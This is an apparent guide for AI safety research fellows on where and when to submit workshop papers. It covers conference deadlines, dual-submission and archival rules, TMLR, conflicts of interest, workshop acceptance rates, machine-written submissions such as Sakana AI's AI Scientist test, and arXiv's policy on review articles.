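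Some workshops at ICML 2026 scheduled their decisions later than the conference allowed. ICML set 15 May as the "universal notification deadline", the day by which every workshop had to tell authors its decisions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took papers until 8 May and scheduled its decisions for 12 June, four weeks after that deadline. According to the AI4GOOD workshop's *Trustworthy AI for Good*, which covered red-teaming, evaluation and monitoring among other topics, the organisers also scheduled decisions late, for 1 June, after extending their deadline to 7 May for abstracts and 9 May for papers.

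The interpretability organisers gave no reason in their announcement. Part of the explanation is that the week between 8 and 15 May is too short to review a workshop's worth of papers. It is less clear why they chose 8 May, but there are two likely reasons.

One difficulty is the short notice. ICML notified organisers on 20 March, and the interpretability workshop's call for papers went out on 8 April. The suggested deadline would have given authors 16 days from the call to prepare a paper, and the later deadline gave them 30.

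The other is the NeurIPS main-track deadline on 6 May, two days earlier. Many people submitting to the workshop would have been working on NeurIPS papers in the last week of April, and could then send the same papers to the workshop. The AI4GOOD deadline fell in the same few days, and its organisers said their abstract policy was the same as that of NeurIPS. I doubt the timing is a coincidence, but I am guessing at the organisers' motives.

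ICML's call, unlike NeurIPS's guidance, mentions no penalty for late decisions.

Other workshops kept to the timetable. Krikamol Muandet's call for the ICML workshop on epistemic intelligence, which is about reasoning under deep uncertainty, gave an extended deadline of 24 April, so the original deadline was earlier. Deadlines for two workshops at the same conference could be two weeks apart, and a winter fellow who missed the earlier one could still meet the later one.

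Authors get less notice than organisers do. In the latest cycles, organisers had about nine weeks between their workshop's acceptance and the suggested paper date at ICLR, seven at NeurIPS and five at ICML, and they needed some of that time to build a website and write a call. Authors who waited for ICML's official list had 18 days. SoLaR opened for submissions 25 days before its deadline in 2024 and 22 days before it in 2025. Those periods are too short to start a project and only just long enough to write one up, which is another reason to have a draft before any call appears.

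Waiting for an OpenReview account can use up much of the time before a workshop deadline. New accounts can take two weeks to activate unless the author signs up with an institutional email address, which many fellows between jobs or degrees won't have. Those fellows should open an account in the first week of the program.

### After the program ends

After the program ends, a summer fellow waits about 15 weeks for the NeurIPS workshops. A winter fellow waits about as long for ICML, and the current autumn cohort will wait nearly 21 weeks for ICLR. Most of the remaining work falls in that period: answering reviewers' comments, preparing the final version, making a poster and traveling to the event.

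The time for revision varies. SoLaR gave authors more than seven weeks between decision and final version in 2024, but only about three in 2025. ICLR's 2027 organisers must put accepted papers on OpenReview by 26 February, the same date decisions are due, so authors may have almost no time to revise before their papers are public. Submitting a rough draft to an ICLR workshop in the hope of fixing it later would be unwise.

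Presenting at a workshop is manageable for fellows who get an extension. Six funded months from early September run past the December workshops, and six from mid-April run past the July ones. Fellows without an extension may be in a new job or back at university by then, with nobody responsible for reminding them about the poster.

Workshops expect authors to attend, and ICML's workshops are now stricter about this than its main track. In 2026, ICML made attendance optional for main-track authors, so a paper can appear in the proceedings without being presented, as long as one author buys a virtual registration. Its workshops are still held in person, with remote talks allowed only in special circumstances such as a refused visa. ICML says a virtual pass covers the live stream and online chat, so it is of little use to someone presenting a poster.

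Individual workshops can be more relaxed about attendance. The AI4GOOD organisers planned for some presenters to take part remotely and required only those giving talks to come to Seoul. It's worth asking about the rules before submitting, and worth having a co-author who plans to attend anyway.

ICML sold out in 2026 for the first time in its history. When the conference opened, 20,456 people had registered to attend in person, compared with a little over 8,000 attendees the year before (ICML, 2026). Weeks earlier, the organisers had warned in a registration update that they were close to a cap set just under the venue's legal limit (ICML, 2026). ICML reserves some places for workshop contributors if the conference sells out, but it asks workshop organisers to estimate how many they need when they first apply, months before they know how many papers they will accept.

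The late decisions made it harder to plan attendance. According to ICML, financial aid applications closed on 18 May, early registration prices ended on 25 May, and aid results came out on 1 June. If every workshop had kept to the 15 May decision date, authors would have known their results three days before the aid deadline. Interpretability authors did not hear until 12 June, so they had to decide about aid and early registration without knowing whether their papers had been accepted. Those who had registered early and were then rejected had five days to cancel, since the conference listing *ICML 2026* gives 17 June as the last day to do so.

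The AI4GOOD organisers told authors to apply for aid whether or not their paper was accepted, because workshop acceptance was very unlikely to affect the aid decision. ICML advised applicants to register at the early price and wait for a refund if they won an award, which is sensible for people who can afford to pay first.

An author who needs a visa has a little over ten weeks to arrange a trip to Sydney, Paris or Atlanta after a NeurIPS workshop decision on 29 September. Authors at the interpretability workshop in Seoul had four weeks. ICLR warns its workshop organisers that the decision date matters especially to contributors who need a visa letter or financial help. Its 2027 decision date leaves them about nine weeks.

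MATS provides US J-1 exchange visas for fellows from abroad who come to Berkeley, but it doesn't offer visa support for its London office. A fellow who finishes in London and needs a US visa would have to start arranging a trip to ICLR as soon as the workshop's decision arrived, and perhaps before.

The conferences pay for very little. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) rules out travel funding, even for organisers and invited speakers. Each workshop gets five free registrations at NeurIPS and ICML, and four at ICLR. ICML notes that these usually go to the main speakers, so someone presenting a poster probably won't get one.

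Some workshops raise money for travel themselves. At AI4GOOD, the Cooperative AI Foundation funded travel support for authors whose accepted papers were about cooperation between AI systems, and there was a separate fund for under-represented groups. The organisers later told applicants who had heard nothing to look for funding elsewhere. Fellows without workshop funding have to rely on the fellowship, the mentor's employer or their own savings. MATS's research managers help with grant applications, and the best time to ask about a travel budget is before the program ends, though the fellow may not yet have a workshop to attend.

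## Where else can the same work be submitted, and when is another outlet better?

A fellow can usually submit the same work to a non-archival workshop and a conference's main track, even while both are reviewing it. Submitting the same or substantially the same work to two venues with overlapping review periods is called dual submission. Archival venues forbid it among themselves because two sets of volunteers would be reviewing a paper that only one venue could publish, but they make an exception for non-archival workshops.

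### What archival venues allow

NeurIPS has the clearest rule. NeurIPS (2026) explicitly permits dual submission to non-archival workshops but forbids authors to send a paper to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it. NeurIPS asks reviewers who recognise a paper from a workshop not to mention the workshop version in their review, because that could reveal who the authors are.

ICML has much the same policy. Its 2026 call bars papers already published, accepted or under review at another conference or journal, but allows work that has been or is being presented at workshops without published proceedings.

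ICLR also exempts papers from workshops without proceedings, and papers on websites without peer review, from its ban on dual submissions. The website exemption is meant for preprints but would also cover a forum post. The wording of the workshop exemption covers only papers that have already been presented, but the ban applies to conferences and journals, so a paper still under review at a workshop is unlikely to be a problem.

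The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) takes short papers year-round. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, authors can't reuse text, figures or results from their own archival papers, which rules out expanded conference papers. They can reuse preprints and work from venues that have publicly declared in writing that they are non-archival. NeurIPS has made that declaration for all its workshops, but ICML hasn't, so for an ICML workshop paper it's worth saving a copy of the workshop's own statement before the website disappears.

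Most of the large computational linguistics conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review. CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning, follows the same policy as ACL Rolling Review. It refuses papers under review at a journal or another conference, and authors can't submit elsewhere until the review is over. The policy covers journals and refereed, archival venues, so authors should still be able to submit to a non-archival workshop, but they can't submit to one with proceedings.

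The rules for COLM's main track need to be checked separately in that year's call for papers. The check is worthwhile because the 2026 deadline for full papers was 31 March, one day after a twelve-week winter project would have finished. One COLM workshop in 2026 allowed authors to submit the same work elsewhere at the same time, and they didn't have to withdraw the other submission if the workshop accepted the paper.

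### What workshops allow

Workshops differ in whether they take papers already submitted to a main track. NeurIPS workshops are meant to turn away published work, but the rule is less clear for papers still under review. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS welcomed papers that the NeurIPS main track was still reviewing, which suited authors who had finished a paper in May and wanted to show it to specialists.

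If both the workshop and the main track accept a paper, it should appear only in the main track under this year's guidance. The author should tell the workshop organisers quickly so that they can give the poster space to somebody else.

ICML workshops can be more relaxed. In 2025, the Actionable Interpretability Workshop had a workshop track for new, unpublished papers of up to four or eight pages, which went through anonymous review without author replies. It also had a conference track for papers that ICML had already accepted. The organisers checked these only for relevance, and authors could send the final conference version unchanged.

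Other workshops accept published work if it is different enough in form or field. Peng (2024), in *Multiple Submissions Policies*, quotes the rule of a NeurIPS workshop on learning from tables. The workshop refused papers from machine learning venues "as-is", but invited four-page versions of NeurIPS main-track papers and welcomed published work from database and language conferences. Peng asked whether three conferences on AI, data and web search counted as machine learning venues, and authors with a published paper from a neighbouring field should ask the same about their own venue.

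The AI for Peace Workshop at ICLR had two non-archival tracks, one for new papers of up to four pages and one for previously published work. It also let authors publish anonymously because the subject is sensitive.

### Workshops with optional proceedings

The most serious mistake is to pick an archival workshop without noticing. In 2026, completed papers of up to eight pages at BlackboxNLP go into the proceedings and can't be published elsewhere. The workshop also accepts two-page abstracts, which stay out of the proceedings and can describe unfinished work or a paper that has appeared at another venue.

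For a fellow with eight good pages, the archival option offers a real publication but closes the usual routes for expanding the work. ICML and ICLR exempt only workshops without proceedings from their rules against resubmitting published work, and TMLR would reject a paper that reused any of the results. The Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) does consider work already published at workshops or conferences, but it tends to get much longer papers than TMLR, so it isn't an easy fallback for a ten-week project.

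BlackboxNLP has a third option, a six-page track for papers that try to reproduce well-known interpretability results. Fellows often start by reproducing something, so the track could suit them. The call doesn't state whether these papers are archival, so an author who plans to expand one should get an answer in writing first.

Workshops in computational linguistics often let authors choose whether their papers appear in the proceedings. The LM Playschool workshop, at the same 2026 conference as BlackboxNLP, offers this choice for work in progress but publishes the reports from its competition in the proceedings. A workshop series can also change its rules when it moves to another conference. The workshop on tables that Peng asked about was at NeurIPS in 2024 and at ACL in 2025. Replying for the workshop, Chang (2025) said it planned to let authors choose between an archival and a non-archival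 track at ACL. A fellow who relied on the previous year's rule could have picked the wrong track.

### One paper at two workshops

No general rule covers submitting the same paper to two workshops, and calls for papers differ. BlackboxNLP accepts two-page abstracts based on papers that have already appeared at any venue. Some NeurIPS and COLM workshops allow authors to submit elsewhere at the same time, which seems to include other workshops. Calls for "novel, unpublished work", such as Actionable Interpretability's, are harder to interpret, because a non-archival paper is technically unpublished, but an organiser who has already seen it at another workshop may not consider it novel.

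Before submitting the same paper to a second workshop, it's best to email the organizers to ask whether they allow this, and to mention the earlier workshop. Presenting twice makes sense if the audiences are different, for example security researchers at one workshop and interpretability researchers at the other. If they are mostly the same people, the second presentation will produce little new feedback and use up reviewers' time.

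### Splitting one result into several papers

Thin slicing is dividing one result into several nearly identical papers. Suppose a team trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model makes a false statement. The probe works on two models, and the team writes a separate paper about each. A team of four has a motive to do this because more papers give its members more chances to be first author.

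NeurIPS may reject two related submissions if publishing one would leave too little new in the other. ICML made its rule stricter in 2026. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that ICML now treats everything an author submits that year as prior work. Authors must cite and discuss their related papers in the main text of each one and attach anonymous copies, or ICML may reject the papers without review.

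Agarwal and colleagues warn that ICML may penalize splitting by rejecting every paper by any author of an offending one, including a group leader who didn't know about the splitting. A mentor with five other submissions therefore has much more to lose than the fellow, and might reasonably refuse to co-author a second paper on the same result.

These rules apply to archival submissions, so a fellow has more freedom with non-archival workshops. A fellow can later combine two short workshop papers on different parts of a project into one main-track paper. Turning one workshop paper into two main-track papers is risky unless each answers a separate question.

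### From four pages in August to a main track

The summer project from the previous section ended on 24 August, five days before NeurIPS workshop papers were due. Suppose it produced the probe for false statements, covering two models and one dataset, and the authors want to submit to ICML's main track in January. The table assumes ICML keeps its 2026 rules for 2027.

| Date | What the authors do | Rule that matters |
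|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2026 | Submit four pages to a NeurIPS workshop | The work can't have appeared at a machine learning conference |
| September | Post a preprint if they want to | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all accept papers with earlier preprints |
| 29 September | Receive the workshop's decision by this date | Acceptance is non-archival, so the main track stays open |
| October to early December | Run the missing experiments | None |
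| 11–13 December | Present the poster | ICML exempts workshops without proceedings |
| 22 January 2027 | Submit eight pages to ICML | No other conference or journal can be reviewing the paper |
| Until ICML decides | Wait, give talks, fix mistakes | They can't advertise the work as an ICML submission |

ICML's exemption would let the authors submit the four-page paper unchanged, but reviewers would reject it for having too little content. ICML asks for reproducible experiments or sound theory to support every claim, and for a proper account of how the work relates to earlier research.

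For the probe, that probably means more models, a second dataset and several repeated runs. The authors would also need to compare the probe with the simplest alternative, asking the model whether its statement was true. If asking works as well as the probe, they need to know before a reviewer points it out. In a short paper they can acknowledge that the comparison is missing, but a main-track paper can't really do without it.

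The extra four pages are easy to write because ICML allows unlimited appendices and the authors can reuse all their text and figures from the workshop version. The experiments are harder and take months, but fellows on an extension are funded for that time. The authors also have nearly six weeks after the workshop to act on feedback from the poster session, though the end-of-year holidays fall in the middle.

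If the workshop posted the paper on OpenReview with the authors' names, the authors have to leave that version out of the references when they submit to ICML. ICML reviews papers anonymously, and a submission can't refer to a version that names its authors.

Submitting the paper to ICLR's main track would be faster. The deadline was 25 September, when the workshop would still be reviewing the short version. The authors would present at the workshop before ICLR's decisions on 16 December, so the paper would not yet be published. If ICLR rejected it, they would have five weeks to improve it for ICML. ICLR treats rejected papers as non-archival and lets authors submit them elsewhere, with or without changes. But the rejected version would stay public, so ICLR is a poor way to get early feedback.

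### Comparing the outlets

The same work can also be shared as a forum post or as a preprint on arXiv (the site where most machine learning researchers post their papers), or submitted to the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) or a conference's main track. For forum posts, safety researchers mostly use LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Most of these options can be combined, so authors are often choosing what order to use them in.

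| Outlet | Speed | Feedback | Permanence | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Usually the same day | Public comments, sometimes none | Lasts as long as the site, and the author can edit it | A few days |
| arXiv preprint | Usually a few days | Only what readers choose to send | Permanent, with every version kept | A complete paper |
| Non-archival workshop | About a month for a NeurIPS decision, 15 weeks to the event | Reviews, and conversation at the poster | Depends on the workshop | Often four to nine pages, plus a trip |
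| TMLR | Median of 97 days to a decision in 2024 | At least three reviewers, with discussion and revision | Permanent, in a journal | A complete paper, and weeks of replies |
| Main track | About 12 to 18 weeks to a decision | Reviews and a formal reply | Permanent, in the proceedings | The most experiments, and often a trip |

A forum post or preprint is better when the result will soon be out of date. A fellow who finds that a safety test gives wrong answers for a model now in use has no good reason to wait until December to report it. If the finding exposes a security weakness, NeurIPS expects authors to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, which is also good practice for a forum post.

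Posting a paper early doesn't prevent a later submission. NeurIPS accepts papers that have already appeared on preprint sites, personal websites or social media, though it may treat "aggressive advertising" during review as a breach of anonymity. It doesn't define the phrase, but one post explaining the result is probably fine, while a month of promotion is risky.

A forum post also suits a result that is too small for four pages, or an idea that didn't work and can be explained in six paragraphs. But nobody has to read it, and a post by an unknown author may get only two comments. A workshop at least assigns reviewers and lets the author present a poster.

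### When TMLR is better than a workshop

TMLR is a strong alternative for a fellow with a small but solid result. Its editors ask whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. A paper that meets both criteria should be accepted even if its significance is modest. Results from ten-week projects are often correct but a bit unexciting, and a main-track reviewer can reject a paper for that lack of excitement alone.

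*2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives an acceptance rate of 69% for papers that got a full review and were not withdrawn. The rate falls to 51% if withdrawn papers and those that editors rejected without review are counted. TMLR's editors wrote the report, and authors probably consider the journal's criteria when choosing what to submit, so 69% isn't a reliable estimate of a fellow's own chance.

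TMLR aims to decide about nine weeks after submission, but the median for short papers in 2024 was nearly fourteen weeks. Cho and colleagues compare this with 126 days at NeurIPS that year and mention the difficulty of finding responsive reviewers. ICLR's current timetable takes 82 days, so TMLR isn't always faster than a conference. A long wait at TMLR isn't a sign of likely rejection. An independent audit, *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, found a rejection rate of about 28% whether authors waited three weeks or three months.

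The main advantage of TMLR is that authors can usually submit as soon as their project ends. However, it stopped taking new papers from 2 December 2025 to 5 January 2026, and it took a similar break the winter before. If it does the same this year, a fellow in the current autumn cohort who finishes on 4 December will have to wait until January.

TMLR's review takes more work than a workshop's. Authors discuss the paper with reviewers for two to four weeks and can revise it as often as needed. The discussion is valuable for someone learning to write papers, but it happens about two months after submission, when a fellow without an extension may have started another job. A team should decide before the program ends who will answer the reviews. It should also check that its mentor hasn't reached TMLR's annual limit on submissions per author.

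A TMLR paper can't go to a conference's main track afterwards, but its authors may still get to present it at a conference. According to TMLR's *Accepted papers*, a "Journal to Conference" certificate makes a paper eligible for a shared track at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors can't count on getting one, since an earlier version of the scheme, for ICLR 2025, selected 75 papers, and TMLR published just over 900 in 2024.

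TMLR is probably the better choice for a fellow who has a finished result, no plans to continue, and time to answer reviewers. The workshop is better if the result is still changing, because publishing in TMLR would make the current version final and rule out reusing it in a larger conference paper.

### When to go straight to the main track

Submitting directly to a main track makes sense when the experiments are complete and an experienced co-author thinks the paper is ready. Sending a short version to a workshop as well takes little extra work.

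NeurIPS expects to set a high bar for the two types of main-track paper that seem suited to short projects. "Concept & Feasibility" is for risky ideas with preliminary results, and "Negative Results" is for understanding why something failed. A negative result needs an explanation that other people can use, and a fellow whose method simply didn't work after nine weeks rarely has one.

This year, ICLR limits each author to one paper where no author has previously published at a major machine learning venue or in a related field. One co-author with such a publication lifts the limit, so it won't affect most fellows who submit with an established mentor. It will affect two unpublished fellows who write up a side project without their mentor.

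ICLR explains the limit with figures from its 2026 conference. About 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. These figures suggest that newcomers working alone will find it harder to get into a main track. They aren't evidence that a fellow's work is weak, because this group also included many low-quality AI-generated papers.

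### Does a workshop draft distract from research?

Some mentors would rather their fellows didn't write a workshop paper. In a ten-week program with one week for choosing a project, two weeks of writing takes up more than a fifth of the remaining time. The deadline can also push fellows toward a safe comparison that will produce a graph by August and away from a risky idea that might produce nothing, although trying risky ideas is a large part of what a fellowship is for.

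The argument is strongest for fellows who will get an extension. They have months to write a better paper, and much of the August draft may be discarded. ICLR tells experienced authors that it most wants their "slow science" and most complete work, which is hard to produce if everyone stops every ten weeks to write up their results.

The opposing argument is that people often don't know what they have found until they try to write it down. A fellow can spend weeks believing that a probe detects lies, then notice while writing the second page that every false statement in the dataset was longer than the true ones, so the probe may only be detecting length. A fellow who notices this in week nine can still ask a mentor and run a check, but by October may no longer have a mentor or a computer to run it on.

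Turning a symposium poster into a four-page paper might take only one extra week. AI writing tools can shorten that, but a fellow who lets a model write the argument is less likely to notice a problem with the dataset.

Writing the draft seems better than not writing it, especially for fellows who are about to leave, because other people rarely see results that aren't written up. Fellows can decide separately whether to submit it. For example, a fellow with an extension whose key experiment will finish in September could write the four pages in August, show them to the mentor, and wait for the next round of workshops.

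## How are workshop papers reviewed, and what does acceptance show?

Workshop reviewing is lighter than main-track reviewing. Volunteers read an anonymous paper, score it and write comments, and the organisers decide about a month after the deadline. Most of the few workshops with known acceptance rates accepted about two thirds of submissions, so acceptance is only mild evidence that a paper is good. The comments can be more useful than the decision if the reviewer knows the subject.

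### From upload to decision

To submit a four-page paper on a probe that detects false statements in two language models, its authors put it into the conference's template, remove their names and upload it to OpenReview. Review is usually double-blind, so authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities.

The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to eight, with unlimited appendices that reviewers did not have to read. A short paper that compares a probe with simply asking the model has to report the result within its four pages, because a reviewer with two other papers to read may never open the appendix.

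Some organisers screen papers before review. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 received 801 submissions, and its chairs ran automated checks for heavily machine-written abstracts and for references to papers that don't exist. One of the chairs then looked at every flagged paper. The chairs rejected 59 papers, about 7% of submissions, and only for nonsensical abstracts or egregiously fabricated references.

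Zamzmi and colleagues ask NeurIPS organisers to plan for three reviews per paper and at most three papers per reviewer, so a workshop needs at least as many reviewers as papers. One NeurIPS 2026 workshop has confirmed just over forty reviewers, enough for about forty papers. By the same standard, the interpretability workshop at ICML would have needed more than 700 expert reviewers from a single subfield.

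Organisers recruit reviewers widely. In 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop asked anyone who had written a paper in the field to review. It also asked, but did not require, first authors of submissions to volunteer. The probe paper could be reviewed by a professor, a doctoral student and a fellow who submitted their own paper the same week. Someone who trained a probe last month may spot a mistake faster than a professor who hasn't written code for years, but will know less about what a typical workshop paper looks like.

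In 2024, reviewers for the interpretability workshop judged papers on originality, technical strength and relevance. The 2025 organisers added reproducibility and encouraged authors to share their code through a service that hides their names. Preparing code to share takes time, so a fellow should do it before the last week of the program.

Main-track authors can usually respond to their reviewers before the decision, in a stage called the rebuttal. The Actionable Interpretability Workshop had no rebuttal in 2025, so authors could not correct a reviewer's misunderstanding before the decision. For example, a reviewer might assume that the team tested the probe on the same statements it used for training. One sentence in the paper about how the team divided the data would prevent this, but the team can't add it after submission.

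Decisions on submissions to the interpretability workshop took 25 days in 2024 and were scheduled to take 35 in 2026. Organisers then sort the accepted papers by how they will appear. At Actionable Interpretability, every accepted paper got a poster, and a few authors also gave a short "spotlight" talk. The venue for the 2026 interpretability workshop had room for roughly 200 posters. The chairs didn't want to reject good papers for lack of space, so they accepted those that didn't fit as virtual posters.

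Workshops and main tracks both use the word "spotlight", which can cause confusion. According to *ICML 2026*, that conference's spotlight papers ranked in the top 2.2% of 23,918 main-track submissions. An author who calls a workshop talk an "ICML spotlight" is claiming a much greater distinction than the paper received.

### Acceptance rates

Organisers often publish either the number of submissions or the accepted papers, but not both, so readers can't calculate an acceptance rate. For example, Agents in the Wild gave a submission count for its first edition, while Principled Design for Trustworthy AI listed its accepted papers.

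The 2024 interpretability workshop is an exception, with 143 submissions and 93 accepted papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an acceptance rate of 70% for another workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), and compares it with the main track of the same conference. ICBINB is about deep learning ideas that fail. It isn't a safety workshop, but it takes the kind of negative result that a fellow might have.

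| Venue | Papers submitted or reviewed | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| New in ML, ICML 2025 | No count available | 100% of serious submissions |
| ICBINB, ICLR 2025 | 43 reviewed | 70% |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2024 | 143 submitted | 65% |
| Main track, ICLR 2025 | No count available | 32% |

These rates match the general ranges in Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), which are 60–70% for workshops like ICBINB and 20–30% for main tracks.

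The 2026 interpretability workshop had in-person poster space for about a quarter of its submissions, which is close to a main track's acceptance rate. But the chairs thought a noticeable share of the submissions were low-effort machine-written papers. Bad submissions lower the acceptance rate without raising the standard, so comparing rates across years or venues can mislead.

The acceptance rate also limits how much readers can infer from acceptance. Suppose that 40 of every 100 submissions are sound, meaning that their experiments support their claims. A workshop that accepts 65 of them must take at least 25 unsound papers, even if its reviewers never make a mistake. At most 40 of the 65 accepted papers are then sound, so acceptance raises the probability that a paper is sound from 40% to at most 62%.

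Acceptance can multiply that probability by at most one divided by the acceptance rate. This limit is about 1.5 for a workshop that accepts 65% of papers and 3.1 for a main track that accepts 32%. If a venue accepts every paper, the limit is exactly 1, and acceptance carries no information about quality.

In the same example, perfect reviewers would reject only unsound papers. A rejection from a workshop that accepts two thirds of its submissions therefore deserves more attention than an acceptance. However, real workshops also reject sound papers that don't fit the theme.

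Main-track review is also unreliable. Lu and colleagues use figures from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which separate groups of reviewers assessed the same papers. The groups reached the same decision on 73% of them, and one group rejected 52% of the papers that the other accepted. The difference between a workshop acceptance and a main-track one is therefore smaller than the figures of 65% and 32% suggest.

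New in ML is at the least selective end of the range. It's for people who haven't yet published at a top conference, including many fellows, and at ICML 2025 it promised to accept every submission except unserious ones such as blank pages. Reviewers suggested improvements. Papers they thought were mature enough to present received "Accepted (Poster)". The others received "Accepted", and their authors could still bring a poster.

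Only the first label and the best paper awards, which went to four teams, involve any judgement of quality. A fellow with a strong mentor probably has better options. But a workshop whose reviewers are there to teach could be more useful than a selective one for someone writing up a side project alone. New in ML is also non-archival.

### When a mentor is an organiser

The NeurIPS 2026 conflict rule, which bars organisers and people as close to them as their PhD students from submitting, doesn't mention fellows.

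The mentor is an organiser and can't submit to the workshop, so a paper the mentor co-authored can't go there, whatever the fellow's status. Removing the mentor's name wouldn't solve the problem. A fellow who has worked full time under someone for ten weeks is in much the same position as a postdoc, and leaving out a person who shaped the research would misrepresent who did it.

Fellows whose mentor is not an organiser face a looser rule. If an organiser and an author merely belong to the same organisation, the guidance requires only that the organiser take no part in assessing the paper.

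This could come up often. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025, for example, included Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who has mentored many MATS fellows, and the London director of MATS. If the same team organised a workshop under the 2026 rule, Nanda's current fellows almost certainly couldn't submit. A MATS fellow with another mentor probably could, as long as the director took no part in the decision. It isn't clear whether running someone's fellowship counts as a personal conflict, so that fellow should email the organisers before the deadline.

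The rule makes sense because organisers choose which papers get in, and a mentor who has discussed a project every week would recognise it even in an anonymous paper. But the rule is hard on fellows with prominent mentors, because a mentor is most likely to organise the workshop closest to their own research. The probe team might have to give up the interpretability workshop and try one on evaluation, where reviewers would know less about probes.

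ICML's 2026 call doesn't bar organisers or their students from submitting, so a fellow whom NeurIPS would exclude from a mentor's workshop might be able to submit to that mentor's workshop at ICML, if the workshop's own rules allow it. Other researchers could fairly give such an acceptance less weight. ICLR made conflict management one of six hard requirements for its 2025 workshop proposals, according to Sui and colleagues.

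### Machine-written papers

In 2025, Sakana AI and its university collaborators tested whether a paper written entirely by machine could pass workshop review. Their system, The AI Scientist, uses language models to come up with an idea, code and run the experiments, and write the paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to ICBINB, with permission from ICLR and the workshop. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were machine-written, but not which ones.

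One paper reported a failed attempt to make neural networks better at combining things they had already learned. Reviewers gave it scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance.

The team had decided in advance to withdraw any paper that passed, so the workshop never formally accepted this one. Sakana AI notes that the organisers skipped their final assessment and could in theory have rejected it, but Lu and colleagues report that the organisers thought acceptance was very likely. The workshop paper stayed withdrawn, and the "later publication" that people sometimes mention is Lu and colleagues' article about the system and the test, which *Nature* published in March 2026.

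The experiment is a weaker result for AI than it sounds. People chose the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't change the papers themselves. If a workshop accepts 70% of its submissions, three papers picked at random would include at least one acceptance about 97% of the time and about two on average, so one acceptance in three is below average. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the team, compares the performance with what a mediocre graduate student might manage. The team reviewed the three papers itself and concluded that none was good enough for ICLR's main track.

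This result is more worrying for workshops. Until recently, even a weak acceptance implied that somebody had spent weeks on a project and understood it. Now a paper can be accepted even if no author could answer a question about it at the poster session.

Acceptance doesn't always mean the reviewers liked a paper. Another group had partly machine-written papers accepted at ICLR 2025 in a Tiny Papers track, a workshop track for very short papers with deliberately lower requirements. The reviewers recommended rejection on average, but the track accepted the papers because it aims to be inclusive. This account comes from Sakana AI, which was defending its claim to have been first.

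Since then, machine-written papers have become a routine problem. Submissions to the interpretability workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, and the share with a single author rose from about 9% in the first edition to 24% in the third. The chairs checked every submission with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. The field was growing quickly anyway, so AI tools explain only part of the increase.

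Reviewers filtered these papers. Rejected papers had the most machine-written text, and Pangram, the detection program, flagged less than a quarter of the text in over 90% of spotlight papers. Pangram detects style, so its results don't show whether the research behind a fluent machine-written paper was good. Still, this pattern would be unlikely if workshop review were close to random.

Machine-written submissions are a problem outside workshops too. NeurIPS found that 273 of 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, had signs of machine writing throughout. The number surprised NeurIPS because audits of Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, had put its false positive rate below 0.1%.

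Workshops have different rules on AI use, but a fellow who used a model to tidy up some English will probably have few problems at most of them. One NeurIPS 2026 workshop bans AI-written papers but allows AI help with editing and code. The simplest test is whether the fellow could explain every sentence to a stranger at the poster session.

### arXiv's rule on workshop review

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would take review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their own discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*.

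A workshop acceptance isn't enough. arXiv's reason is that workshop review "generally does not meet the same standard of rigor of traditional peer review".

arXiv made the change because of the number of papers it was getting. HKUST Library quotes its complaint that language models have made papers without new results quick and easy to write. Many of the surveys, in a line that 404 Media quotes, were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

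The rule doesn't cover ordinary research papers, so the probe team can still post its paper on arXiv. It mostly affects fellows working on governance. If SoLaR's non-technical track accepted a fellow's argument for licensing AI developers, that acceptance wouldn't get the paper into arXiv's computer science section. The fellow could post it on a forum or submit it to a conference that reviews position papers properly, such as NeurIPS, which has a track for them.

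At least one researcher objected online that arXiv has the comparison backwards, because experts in a narrow area run the specialised workshops, whose reviews are often better than a big conference's. This is plausible for a workshop with forty papers and forty carefully chosen reviewers, but much less so for one with 801 papers that has to take whoever volunteers.

arXiv's moderators can't investigate every workshop, so they need a simple rule, and "generally" leaves room for exceptions that the rule itself doesn't make. It would be a mistake to treat the wording as a finding about any particular workshop, since the notice is about moderation and doesn't compare actual reviews.

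### Selection or feedback?

Acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality, as the critics argue. A workshop with a 65% acceptance rate rejects only 35% of submissions, and the Sakana AI experiment suggests that a competent but unremarkable paper will often be accepted.

Organisers could reply that they never meant acceptance to show much. NeurIPS judges workshop proposals partly on how much opportunity for discussion they offer, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 interpretability program to encourage debate between two camps in the field. If the purpose is discussion, a high acceptance rate helps because it lets more authors present posters and debate their work with other researchers. Acceptance at a workshop that rejected 70% of its papers would look more impressive on a CV, but the workshop would help fewer people.

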